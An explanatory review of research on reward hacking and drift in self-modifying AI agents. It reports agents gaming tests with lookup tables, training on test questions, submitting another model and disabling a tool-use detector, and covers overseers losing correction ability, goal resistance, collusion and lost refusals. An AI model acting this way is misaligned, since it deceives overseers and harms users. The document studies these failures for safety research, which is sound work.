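Self-critique cut kernel hacking by 17 points in one configuration and 19 in another, but the second also raised hacking on algorithms by about 21 points. A 15% chance worked while 10% and 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so part of that result may be luck. The algorithm figures are even less certain because they come from only ten problems. More fundamentally, the critique changes what the agent proposes but not the acceptance rule, so the search will still favour a proposal that contains a trick if it scores highest.

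### Longer programs and larger gaps

The same team built a benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), to test whether the problem gets worse on larger projects. Agents write 30 programs from scratch, whose reference versions range from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a held-out test might do both in the same query.

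Nearly every agent came close to full marks on the visible tests, so the differences appeared only in the held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates. The 90th percentile of that gap, which marks the worst tenth of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

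In one run, an agent had to write a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. An early version was a real compiler with 7,900 lines, and it scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. A later version was a 2,900-line lookup table, which the agent made by running the test programs through an existing compiler and storing the results. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The search selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

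Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, although it could equally be unfinished work on a hard problem. For a self-modifying agent, the cause makes little difference to the decision, because the rule takes only the score into account.

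More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9 but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler. Human supervision helped but did not solve the problem. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, which its development tests had never covered.

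### Agents that cheat when they train models

Training a model gives an agent more ways to raise a score dishonestly. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small untuned language model, a benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor, and asked them to train the model to do well on the benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Another language model checked the code for violations, and a run that broke the rules received only the untuned model's score.

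The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% in March 2026, compared with 7.5% for the untuned models and 51.1% for the official versions that companies had tuned. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that later systems have improved on these results. The paper also generates tasks of this kind for training agents, so cheating that the checks miss could become a learned habit.

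In an extended set of runs, the checker flagged five agents a total of 23 times for using test material. Twelve of those flags were for Opus 4.6, in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed function names, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times so the model would memorise them. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a company's finished model instead.

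Some violations look more like forgetting. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with a paid OpenAI service. More than four hours later, after repeated failures, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text available to the model.

Rank and colleagues' results give only weak support to their suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more. They point out that their best agent was also the most frequent offender, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with 21.6%, had no flags. SpecBench even found smaller gaps in stronger models, but it mostly measures whether a program works as a whole, which stronger models are better at. An agent may get better at both honest work and cheating at the same time, and neither benchmark separates the two well enough to show which improves faster.

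### When a gamed score becomes runaway error

A gap that widens within one run becomes runaway error only if the gamed result becomes the next round's optimiser and makes further gaming more likely. In the workshop study and SpecBench, the program being optimised carries a trick from one step to the next, but the agent that edits it runs on the same model and scaffold throughout. A lookup table inside a compiler does not change the agent that wrote it. In PostTrainBench the product is a language model, but that model never trains the next one. Both conditions could be met if SICA, for example, accepted a change to its own code because of a trick.

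Whether a trick can spread depends partly on where it is stored. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares tricks in a model's weights, in the selection among its answers, and in its stored instructions. A trick that wins one best-of-n selection affects one answer, while a trick in a shared prompt or memory affects every later task. In one working system, an automatic change to the prompt taught the model the vocabulary its judge preferred. The judge then passed 80.0% of the model's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model identified defects no more accurately. People can read and undo such a change more easily than a change to weights, although its effects are hard to predict from the text.

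The closest test of carrying a gamed result forward comes from ordinary model training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of the process that Gao and colleagues had studied. In each round, a gold model compared new answers, a proxy learned from the comparisons, and training optimised a small language model against the proxy. When each round restarted from the original language model and the proxy learned from all comparisons so far, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round.

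When each round instead continued from the previous round's language model, the model overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the proxy had been trained on new comparisons. Gao and colleagues had calculated that a fresh proxy in each of k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the final gold reward, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. The experiment suggests that a badly overoptimised starting point can break that assumption.

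Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which left later training with little to improve. The failure resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's stagnation without its archive more than it resembles accelerating errors. The language model also did not help design its own training, so even this experiment does not test whether an optimiser that has been shaped by gaming a score becomes more prone to gaming. The agents in AIDE² do rewrite themselves, and reward hacking on held-out kernel tasks declined along the system's lineage, according to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

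## What happens when the agent changes or replaces its own judge

An agent that exploits a weak test leaves the test unchanged, so a better test can still expose the trick. A self-modifying agent may also be able to influence the judge, meaning whatever produces the score. Some agents can edit the judge or the records it reads. Others have no separate judge and score their own work.

### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

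An early case is EURISKO, a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, such as "generalise an operator that has often succeeded". Lenat stored the heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so they could also rewrite one another. Each heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

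Often this worked as intended. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program generalised one heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it never really was, so EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules against similar changes. It tracked how those rules performed and eventually kept two.

Another of the program's own heuristics, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't at first see what it did so well. Whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO routinely recorded authorship. According to the journalist George Johnson, every concept initially listed Lenat as its creator, and over time more of them listed heuristics.

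EURISKO also used Worth to choose which heuristics to run, favoring the higher score when other considerations were equal. False credit could therefore give H59 more chances to run and receive more credit, which is how a runaway error would start. In this case, Worth had a maximum value, and Lenat looked closer because H59's score was so high.

This kind of trick was harder to prevent than to spot because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally moved a small part of the program into a protected "meta-level" that the rest could not modify.

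EURISKO avoided another problem by luck. One of its heuristics was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

### An agent that removed the error markers

In an experiment on invented tool use, the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine hid the scoring code from the agent, but an agent defeated it anyway. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, six software tests appeared to pass in a thousandth of a second, although none of them ran. According to Sakana AI's account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, such a log stayed in the model's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

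Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of stopping agents from inventing records of tool use. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code added special markers to the record. A model that imitated these records in plain text tended to copy the markers too, which made the imitation detectable. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it earned one point if no inventions were detected in its log and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model.

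Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 without gaming the detector. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried remedies such as deleting reported results when no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had replaced the markers with a different record format despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector found nothing because the model no longer had markers to copy, but the underlying problem remained.

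A comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format. The comment reads like routine tidying, and the edit alone does not show whether the model meant to disable the detector.

The developers found the change by reading the archive's record of every modification. Sakana AI reports genuine solutions "in many instances" and marker removal "in some cases", but gives no rate for either. The agents gamed the score less often when they could not see the checking functions, but the detector still relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote. Protecting a judge therefore means protecting the records it reads as well as its code. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems a part they cannot modify that can evaluate and halt the rest, which resembles Lenat's remedy.

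### When the majority vote is the answer key

Training on mathematics problems usually rewards a model when its answer matches a known correct one. Correct answers are expensive to collect, and for problems beyond human ability nobody has them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the known answers with the model's own majority vote.

In each step, a model with 7 billion weights wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The most common final answer to a problem became its label, whether or not it was right. Answers that matched the label received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model's answers determined the labels in the next step.

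At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that from training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. That peak was about three quarters of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached.

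The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This makes every vote unanimous, which gives the highest possible reward.

Voting works at first because a model's correct answers agree with one another, while its mistakes tend to differ. But when one particular mistake is the most common answer, training rewards it, so it becomes more frequent and wins later votes more easily. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for this. If a share p of the answers agrees with the winner, training fully on that vote would change the share to

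new share = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the formula, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. The formula multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), though a real training step moves only part of the way. The table shows an invented example in which each update doubles the odds. At the start, 40% of the model's answers give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one, and the rest are scattered. The wrong answer wins the first vote and every later one.

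| Updates so far | Wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that the wrong answer wins the next vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 63% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 98% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | over 99.9% |

The first vote is close to a coin toss, but the loop almost always repeats its result. If the right answer had won it, that answer's share would have risen to 52%, the wrong answer's would have fallen to 30%, and the right answer would probably have kept winning.

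He and colleagues prove that if the same answer wins every vote and each update increases its share, that share approaches 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, in which training makes the model certain to give its most common answer, whether or not that answer is true. Both results describe runaway error when the winning answer is wrong.

He and colleagues also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 25 problems, one at a time, using the model's own confidence as the reward instead of a vote. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

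### What delays the collapse

Better settings postpone the collapse but have not prevented it in long runs on large sets of problems. He et al. tuned the settings for majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the training problems.

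Each reward failed differently. One was the probability of the whole answer, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer because it is the product of the probabilities of the answer's parts. Training on it made the model's answers too short. Two others measured average certainty per word or word fragment, and the model raised that average by repeating itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model trained on majority votes gave "0" as its final answer even after correct reasoning.

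*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training in every model it tested except one specialised in mathematics. That model stayed stable with majority voting on mathematics problems, but a reward for confidence made it collapse after about 200 steps. He et al. conclude that the timing of collapse depends mainly on how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness. Step counts measured on small models may therefore not apply to the largest ones.

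The simplest of several remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so having the correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point. This brings back an outside judge, but only for that small share of problems.

They also let the original model vote once and kept its labels for the whole run. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing labels. Some of the fixed labels were wrong, but they could not gain support during training. This is the most direct evidence that the collapse comes from updating the judge along with the model, rather than from wrong labels alone.

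Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems also stayed stable for at least three passes. These problems could be identified by how often the model's answers agreed, without knowing the correct answers. Very small sets are safe for a different reason. With only 30 problems, the model's answers to each one soon agreed, so the reward had nothing more to change and accuracy stayed high. *Co-rewarding* reduced the collapse by instead rewarding agreement between answers to a question and answers to a rephrased version of it.

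Rewarding a wrong vote does not always harm a model's answers to other problems. He et al. trained a model separately on six problems where the rewarded answer was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. Sharpening the model's preferences helped on those two because its confidence better matched which answers were correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

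For longer runs, He and colleagues favour checks whose reliability does not depend on the model, such as running a program or verifying a proof with a proof checker. These checks remove the self-reinforcing vote but do not prevent ordinary reward hacking, because the tests can still be incomplete.

### Would an agent choose easier goals?

EURISKO and the voting models did not weigh up what a new judge would mean for their future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, ask what an agent would do if it could. In their model, the agent acts on the world at each step and can also choose its goals for the next step. Its goals are a utility function, which gives every situation a value between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later utility count for less, so the most an agent can ever expect is

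1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

The result depends on how the agent values the future, and Everitt and colleagues define three ways.

| Agent | Goals it uses to value the future | Behaviour it expects from itself | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it would have by then | Its present plan | Prefers trivial goals |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present plan | Is indifferent, so may damage itself |
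| Realistic | Its present goals | What its changed self would do | Keeps acting on its original goals |

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 in every situation. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the maximum total utility is 10, and honest play would earn 0.6 per move, or 6 in total. The hedonistic agent values the change at 10 and makes it. The realistic agent predicts that its changed self would have no reason to win. If careless play earned 0.1 per move by its present goals, the change would be worth only 1, so the agent declines. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before and values both options at 6.

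The general argument works the same way. A goal that every situation satisfies always yields 1 / (1 − γ), the most any goal can yield, so a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt it. Suppose instead that a change would lead a realistic agent to act worse, by its present goals, in a situation that might arise. The change has a lower expected value than staying the same, so a perfectly rational agent rejects it. Repeating this reasoning at each step shows that every later version still acts optimally by the original goals.

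Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only if it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that may also choose between equally good options at random.

Stable goals are not always desirable. If the designers specified the original goals badly, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct them.

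### Agents that are only nearly rational

The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allow each decision to fall short of the best by a small amount ε. Discounting then creates a loophole. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so the agent can accept a self-modification that leads to a later loss of up to

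δ = ε / γ^(t−1)

The loss cannot exceed the maximum value, 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that maximum is 10, so an ε of 0.1 is 1% of it. The possible loss is then 0.3 at step 11 and 1 at step 23, and by step 45 the agent could lose all 10. An agent with the same ε that cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.1.

Mistaken knowledge does not compound in this way. Suppose an agent always finds the best action according to its utility function, but that function is off by up to 0.01 in every situation. With the same γ, the agent can lose up to 0.2. This limit does not grow over time because the agent protects its almost correct goals from further change.

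These figures are worst cases because Tětek and colleagues assume the agent can make any modification at any time and nobody corrects it. Testing each new version could catch some of the damage, if the test measures it.

Existing self-modifying agents are much further from the ideal. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep changes based on their present score, without calculating how later versions will behave. Majority-vote training most resembles the ignorant agent, because the present model judges each update and the reward doesn't account for the update's effect on the next judge. Yet training can end with the kind of goal a hedonistic agent would choose, one the model can satisfy by repeating a single answer. The proof that rational agents preserve their goals therefore has little bearing on these systems. A fixed judge outside the agent's control, such as the frozen labels in Shafayat's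 experiment, does more to keep their goals stable.

### The delusion box

An agent can keep its goals and still falsify the evidence that they have been met. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent program what it observes. They ask which of four ideal agents would use the box.

An agent that seeks reward would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, while leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

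P > 1 / (2 − r)

With an average reward of 0.5, that means a probability of two thirds. An agent with a particular goal would make itself observe that the goal had been achieved, and one that seeks correct predictions would feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would generally leave the box alone, because inputs it creates itself teach it nothing about the world.

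Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. An agent with guaranteed maximum reward can then gain only by receiving it for longer. In a simplified case, they argue that it does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive unchanged.

When the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers, it used a cruder version of the same trick, leaving the scoring rule intact but giving it misleading evidence. That evidence went to an outside detector, whereas the delusion box alters what the agent itself observes. Everitt and colleagues state that their result does not cover altered inputs. Ring and Orseau add that requiring a Gödel machine to prove a change is beneficial would not prevent it from using the box either. If the utility function counts only the reward received, a proof that faking the reward increases utility would be correct.

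Hibbard responds by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that knows it has faked an observation would then gain nothing from it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

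## How behaviour that nobody measures drifts

A self-modifying agent can change for the worse even when its judge works as intended. A coding benchmark measures whether programs run correctly, but not whether the agent would admit that a task has failed or refuse to write malware. If an accepted edit alters those habits, the score doesn't show it, and the next round starts from the altered agent. Drift is the buildup of such changes over rounds.

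### Chance and hitchhiking

Some drift is pure chance. Suppose each accepted edit randomly raises or lowers an agent's refusal rate for harmful requests by 2 percentage points, regardless of its effect on the score. The changes partly cancel out, so after k accepted edits the rate is typically 2 × √k points above or below where it began. After 25 edits, that is 10 points.

Other traits hitchhike on the score. Perhaps edits that make an agent more willing to carry out any request also help it finish more tasks. A loop that keeps the best scorer of n variants then pushes willingness steadily upwards:

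average shift per round = r × e(n) × s

Here r is the correlation between the trait and the score among the variants, s is the spread of the trait, and e(n) is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With a modest correlation of 0.3, a spread of 2 points and five variants, the trait shifts by 0.7 points per round, or about 17 points after 25 rounds. Chance matters more than hitchhiking for roughly the first eight rounds, and less after that. Hitchhiking can also change a trait for the better, as when reward hacking declined in AIDE² although nothing selected against it.

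Neither route is runaway error by itself, because the size of each step doesn't depend on the steps before it. An unselected trait may even fade. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a tendency to mention owls through ten generations of language models. The first model learned it from text about owls, and each later model trained only on numbers that its predecessor had written. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers at generation one and 21.1% at generation ten, compared with none of 300 answers from the untouched model. The signal measured in the models' internal activity faded less, with 47% to 58% of the original remaining. A test of outward behaviour could therefore miss part of a trait that later models still carry.

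### Four paths to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the broadest set of measurements in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked along four paths for "misevolution", their term for self-modification that leads to undesirable or harmful results.

The first path is self-training, in which a model updates its own weights. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding tasks and then learns by solving them. The versions tested, with 7 and 14 billion weights, all became less safe on collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench. A model with 70 billion weights also became less safe after training on planning tasks from a system called AgentGen. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising what it recently got wrong, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

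When an agent modifies itself through memory, its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down the strategies that had worked. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, down from 99.4%, and produced working malicious code for 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%.

In a second memory experiment, seven models received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the feedback each action had received. The models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, whether or not it suited the new case. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. An average of 71.8% of responses across the models worked against the user or the business, compared with none when the models had no records.

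Shao and colleagues tested how agents make and reuse tools by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent wrote a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, it reused the tool where a security flaw could do damage. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate test, six models examined popular open-source projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. The model that refused most often still adopted the code in all but 7.3% of cases.

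The fourth path is the workflow, the order in which an agent's parts run. The program AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for ordinary programming exercises. The resulting workflow writes three solutions, then has a model pick or combine the best. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen was 5.6%, compared with 36.3% for the original single step. The final step selected for detail, so it chose code that really contacted an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. This is a clear case of hitchhiking, since favouring complete answers helps on exercises but does harm on malicious requests. Repetition may also contribute. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents gave themselves a similar routine.

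| Path | Measure | Before | After | Course over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | Continuing decline over 200 steps |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | One drop, measured after three rounds |
| Memory (records of past cases) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | Sudden jump in a separate 100-round run |
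| Tools (written and reused) | Unsafe cases | not measured | 65.5% | Single measurement |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | One drop, measured after 20 rounds |

Only repeated measurements can show whether drift reinforces itself, and two of the experiments include them. For self-training, Shao and colleagues tested two Absolute-Zero models every ten steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline in safety. They call the decline cumulative, but it was steady rather than accelerating. Some of it may reflect greater ability rather than less caution, because one of the two was a base model, which has not been trained to be an assistant, and a model that gets better at answering questions also gets better at answering harmful ones.

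The other repeated test followed a customer service agent through 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred the rule that refunds bring high ratings. Such a rule can reinforce itself, because each further refund that earns a good rating adds another example to the agent's memory. This experiment came closest to runaway error, though it used one model and ten test questions per measurement.

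Shao and colleagues tried several simple repairs, but none fully worked. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety reminder in the AFlow workflow raised them from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training brought the Absolute-Zero model up to 62.75%, still short of its original level. Asking agents to assess outside code before adopting it helped most, raising one model's refusals from 7.3% to 69.0%.

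### Tipping points

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that an agent that learns from its own rewards can go beyond gradual decline and reach a point where experience overrides its training, after which the change often reinforces itself.

In their first experiment, on habit, Han and colleagues gave an agent mathematics problems that it could solve either by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 units from its score, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The models can usually solve the easy problems unaided, so using the tool on them usually wastes half a unit. On hard problems, the tool improves the expected score if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The researchers put between zero and five solved easy problems into the agent's history, then measured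 how often it used the tool on hard ones. They tested two ordinary models and versions of one of them that they had trained to use the tool with two standard methods, DPO and GRPO.

| Easy problems in the history | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DPO | Qwen3-4B with GRPO | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% | 45.2% |
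| 3 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 47.1% |

The gains from the extra training didn't last. The GRPO version began 12 points above the untrained model in tool use and ended almost 8 points below it, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Its tool use fell by 15.9 points after the first easy problem and by another 5.1 after the fifth. A runaway decline would have sped up rather than slowed, so the figures do not look like a tipping point.

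The second experiment fits the name better. In each round, eight agents decide whether to collude. If at least four do, each colluder's capital grows by 20%. If fewer do, each colluder loses 20%. Agents that stay out keep what they have. Everyone then sees what the others did. Under these payoffs, colluding is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds one half. A colluding agent needs at least three of the other seven to join in. If they decide independently, the chance of that passes one half when each colludes about 36% of the time.

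The untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO, well above the break-even point, and to 35.7% with GRPO, almost exactly at it. Collusion then rose over the three rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged further attempts instead. A shared memory can therefore produce real feedback in either direction, depending on the rules of the game. This game rewarded collusion, so the agents were learning correctly from a badly designed environment.

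### How reward-seeking spreads in training

Selecting agents for a higher score could also spread traits that the score isn't meant to measure. A general inclination to please the judge is one of the most worrying, because it helps on any task that is judged. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like an obedient one, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

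Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that developers prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as a grader gap:

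grader gap = (use of the style when the grader favours it) − (use of the style when the developers favour it)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from early to late versions. It changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

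The difference also appeared in a test of honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete the task without it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke the promise almost as often as it did after learning that graders reward finishing the task, so most of its gap comes from becoming more honest once it believed that graders reward honesty.

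The trend came from one training run, and its strength varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on how it was trained.

A simple equation from evolutionary theory describes how such a trait could spread. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model shows a behaviour. Its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the basic form of the replicator equation, each batch of training changes them by a fixed amount:

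change in log-odds = c × g

Here g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's rewards are above those of the alternatives, and c is a constant that depends on the training method. While the behaviour is rare, its share grows almost exponentially, because the more common it becomes, the more chances it has to earn reward. A rewarded mistake therefore makes itself more likely for a time, but growth slows as the share approaches 100%, so a single behaviour cannot keep growing indefinitely.

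*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested an equation of this type on real training. With the constant fitted on a single run, predictions made before reinforcement learning began correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in reward across 318 runs. The equation also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A developer who thinks to measure a trait beforehand can therefore partly predict whether it will hitchhike.

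Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so researchers can tell which pressure caused a change.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified calculation with the replicator equation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a narrow trick works in only one environment and starts there at odds of 1 to 1,000 against ordinary behaviour. A general habit of working out what the grader will reward starts at 1 to 1,000,000 but works everywhere. Training has 1,000 batches in total, and each batch in which either one works multiplies its odds by 1.02.

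| | Starting odds | After 1,000 batches in one environment | After 100 batches in each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trick | 1 to 1,000 | 398,000 to 1 | 1 to 138 |
| General habit | 1 to 1,000,000 | 398 to 1 | 398 to 1 |

In a single environment, the trick stays a thousand times as common as the habit. With ten environments, each trick gets only a tenth of the practice, while the habit gets all of it and comes to dominate. This calculation assumes that the habit pays equally well in every environment and carries over fully between them, and real training doesn't guarantee either. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety in environments can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start.

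Testing each change to a self-modifying agent on more kinds of task makes narrow tricks less useful, but it may leave a general skill at passing tests as the best remaining shortcut.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Learning to reward-hack can also change a model's other behaviour. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in its training tasks also misbehaved in situations unlike those tasks, for example by sabotaging research. Højmark and colleagues saw a related change in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

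Part of the remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly permit the cheat. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says this may help because an obedient model then earns as much reward as one that ignores its developers' wishes, so training is less likely to favour the disobedient model. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial solution because the cheating can still lead to other unwanted behaviour.

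Penalising every cheat that a monitor detects has a different weakness, since the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from detected cheats but confine that learning to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. This can prevent even cheats that the monitor missed, while the model still learns the intended task. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

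*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a large and deliberately varied set of coding tasks that they could cheat on. The models learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned in other ways. A self-modifying agent that games its benchmark may also pick up worse habits, but these experiments suggest that it won't necessarily do so.

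### Is this only forgetting?

A sceptic could argue that much of this evidence has little to do with self-modification. Further training often weakens the effects of a model's safety training, even when the new material is harmless, and no matter who chose it. On this view, an Absolute-Zero model becomes less safe for the same reason as a model that a company trains on its customer records.

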